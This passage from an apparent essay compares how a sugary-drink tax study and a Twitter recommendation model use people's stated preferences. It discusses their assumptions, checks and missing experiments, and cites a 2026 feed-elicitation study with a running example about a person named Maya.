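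Neither result establishes that people are better off with the feeds they ask for. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) comes closer, because participants compared the finished feeds. When the researchers built a feed from an interview about what a person wanted, participants preferred it to the baseline feed 40 per cent of the time and preferred the baseline 38 per cent of the time. They also felt more strongly about the interview-based feeds, both when they liked them and when they didn't. A system can evidently learn a good deal about some people from an interview and draw the wrong conclusions about others, and on average participants were about as happy with a feed that ignored what they had said.

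### A size and a sorting

The soda estimate and the Twitter model use people's statements in nearly opposite ways.

| | Sugary drinks | Twitter notifications |
|---|---|---|
| The statement | A general admission, given when a survey asked for it | A rejection of one item, volunteered by a small minority |
| What the researchers assumed about it | "Not at all" means full self-control | Nobody rejects an item they value |
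| What they calculated | The average size of a bias, in cents per ounce | The probability that a user valued an item |
| Other inputs that matter most | Controls for how much people enjoy soda | The assumed worthlessness of random notifications |
| Checks | Nutrition questions with right answers, a second opinion from the household, and a tax recalculated with the self-control part halved or removed | Whether the results looked sensible |
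| Main check they lacked | An experiment that changed people's self-control | A survey of users who never press the button |

The general admission is vague, but the researchers could vary how much they trusted it and see how much the tax changed. Milli, Belli and Hardt's anchor is more specific and seems more believable as a statement about a single item, but they fixed its reliability at 100 per cent and didn't report how the results would change at, say, 90. Their estimates for likes and replies could be badly wrong if the button's few users are unusual, even if they are all sincere.

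Both methods also need data from many people. Allcott and colleagues estimated the effect of self-control by comparing people who admitted to a problem with people who didn't. If the learner only had data from Maya, she could say that she orders takeaway more often than she should, but it couldn't make an estimate without anyone to compare her with. It could use an estimate from thousands of other households, but it would then have to assume that she means the same thing by "should" as they do. Similarly, the Twitter model learns a single meaning of a like for all users. A takeaway app could add a "suggest this less often" button and learn from everyone's orders which kinds people tend to regret, but it would be guessing about Maya if she never pressed the button.

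Experiments could test some of the assumptions in both studies. If the nutrition part of the soda estimate is right, teaching people with average knowledge as much as a dietitian knows should reduce their purchases by about 17 per cent. To test the self-control part, a shop could let some customers order their drinks a week in advance. Those who answered "Definitely" should order much less than they would buy on the spot, while those who answered "Not at all" should order about the same amount. If both groups reduced their orders equally, or neither did, the admissions would be weak evidence about self-control. Twitter could ask a random sample of users whether they had valued a notification, and check whether about 65 per cent of those who had clicked on it said yes.
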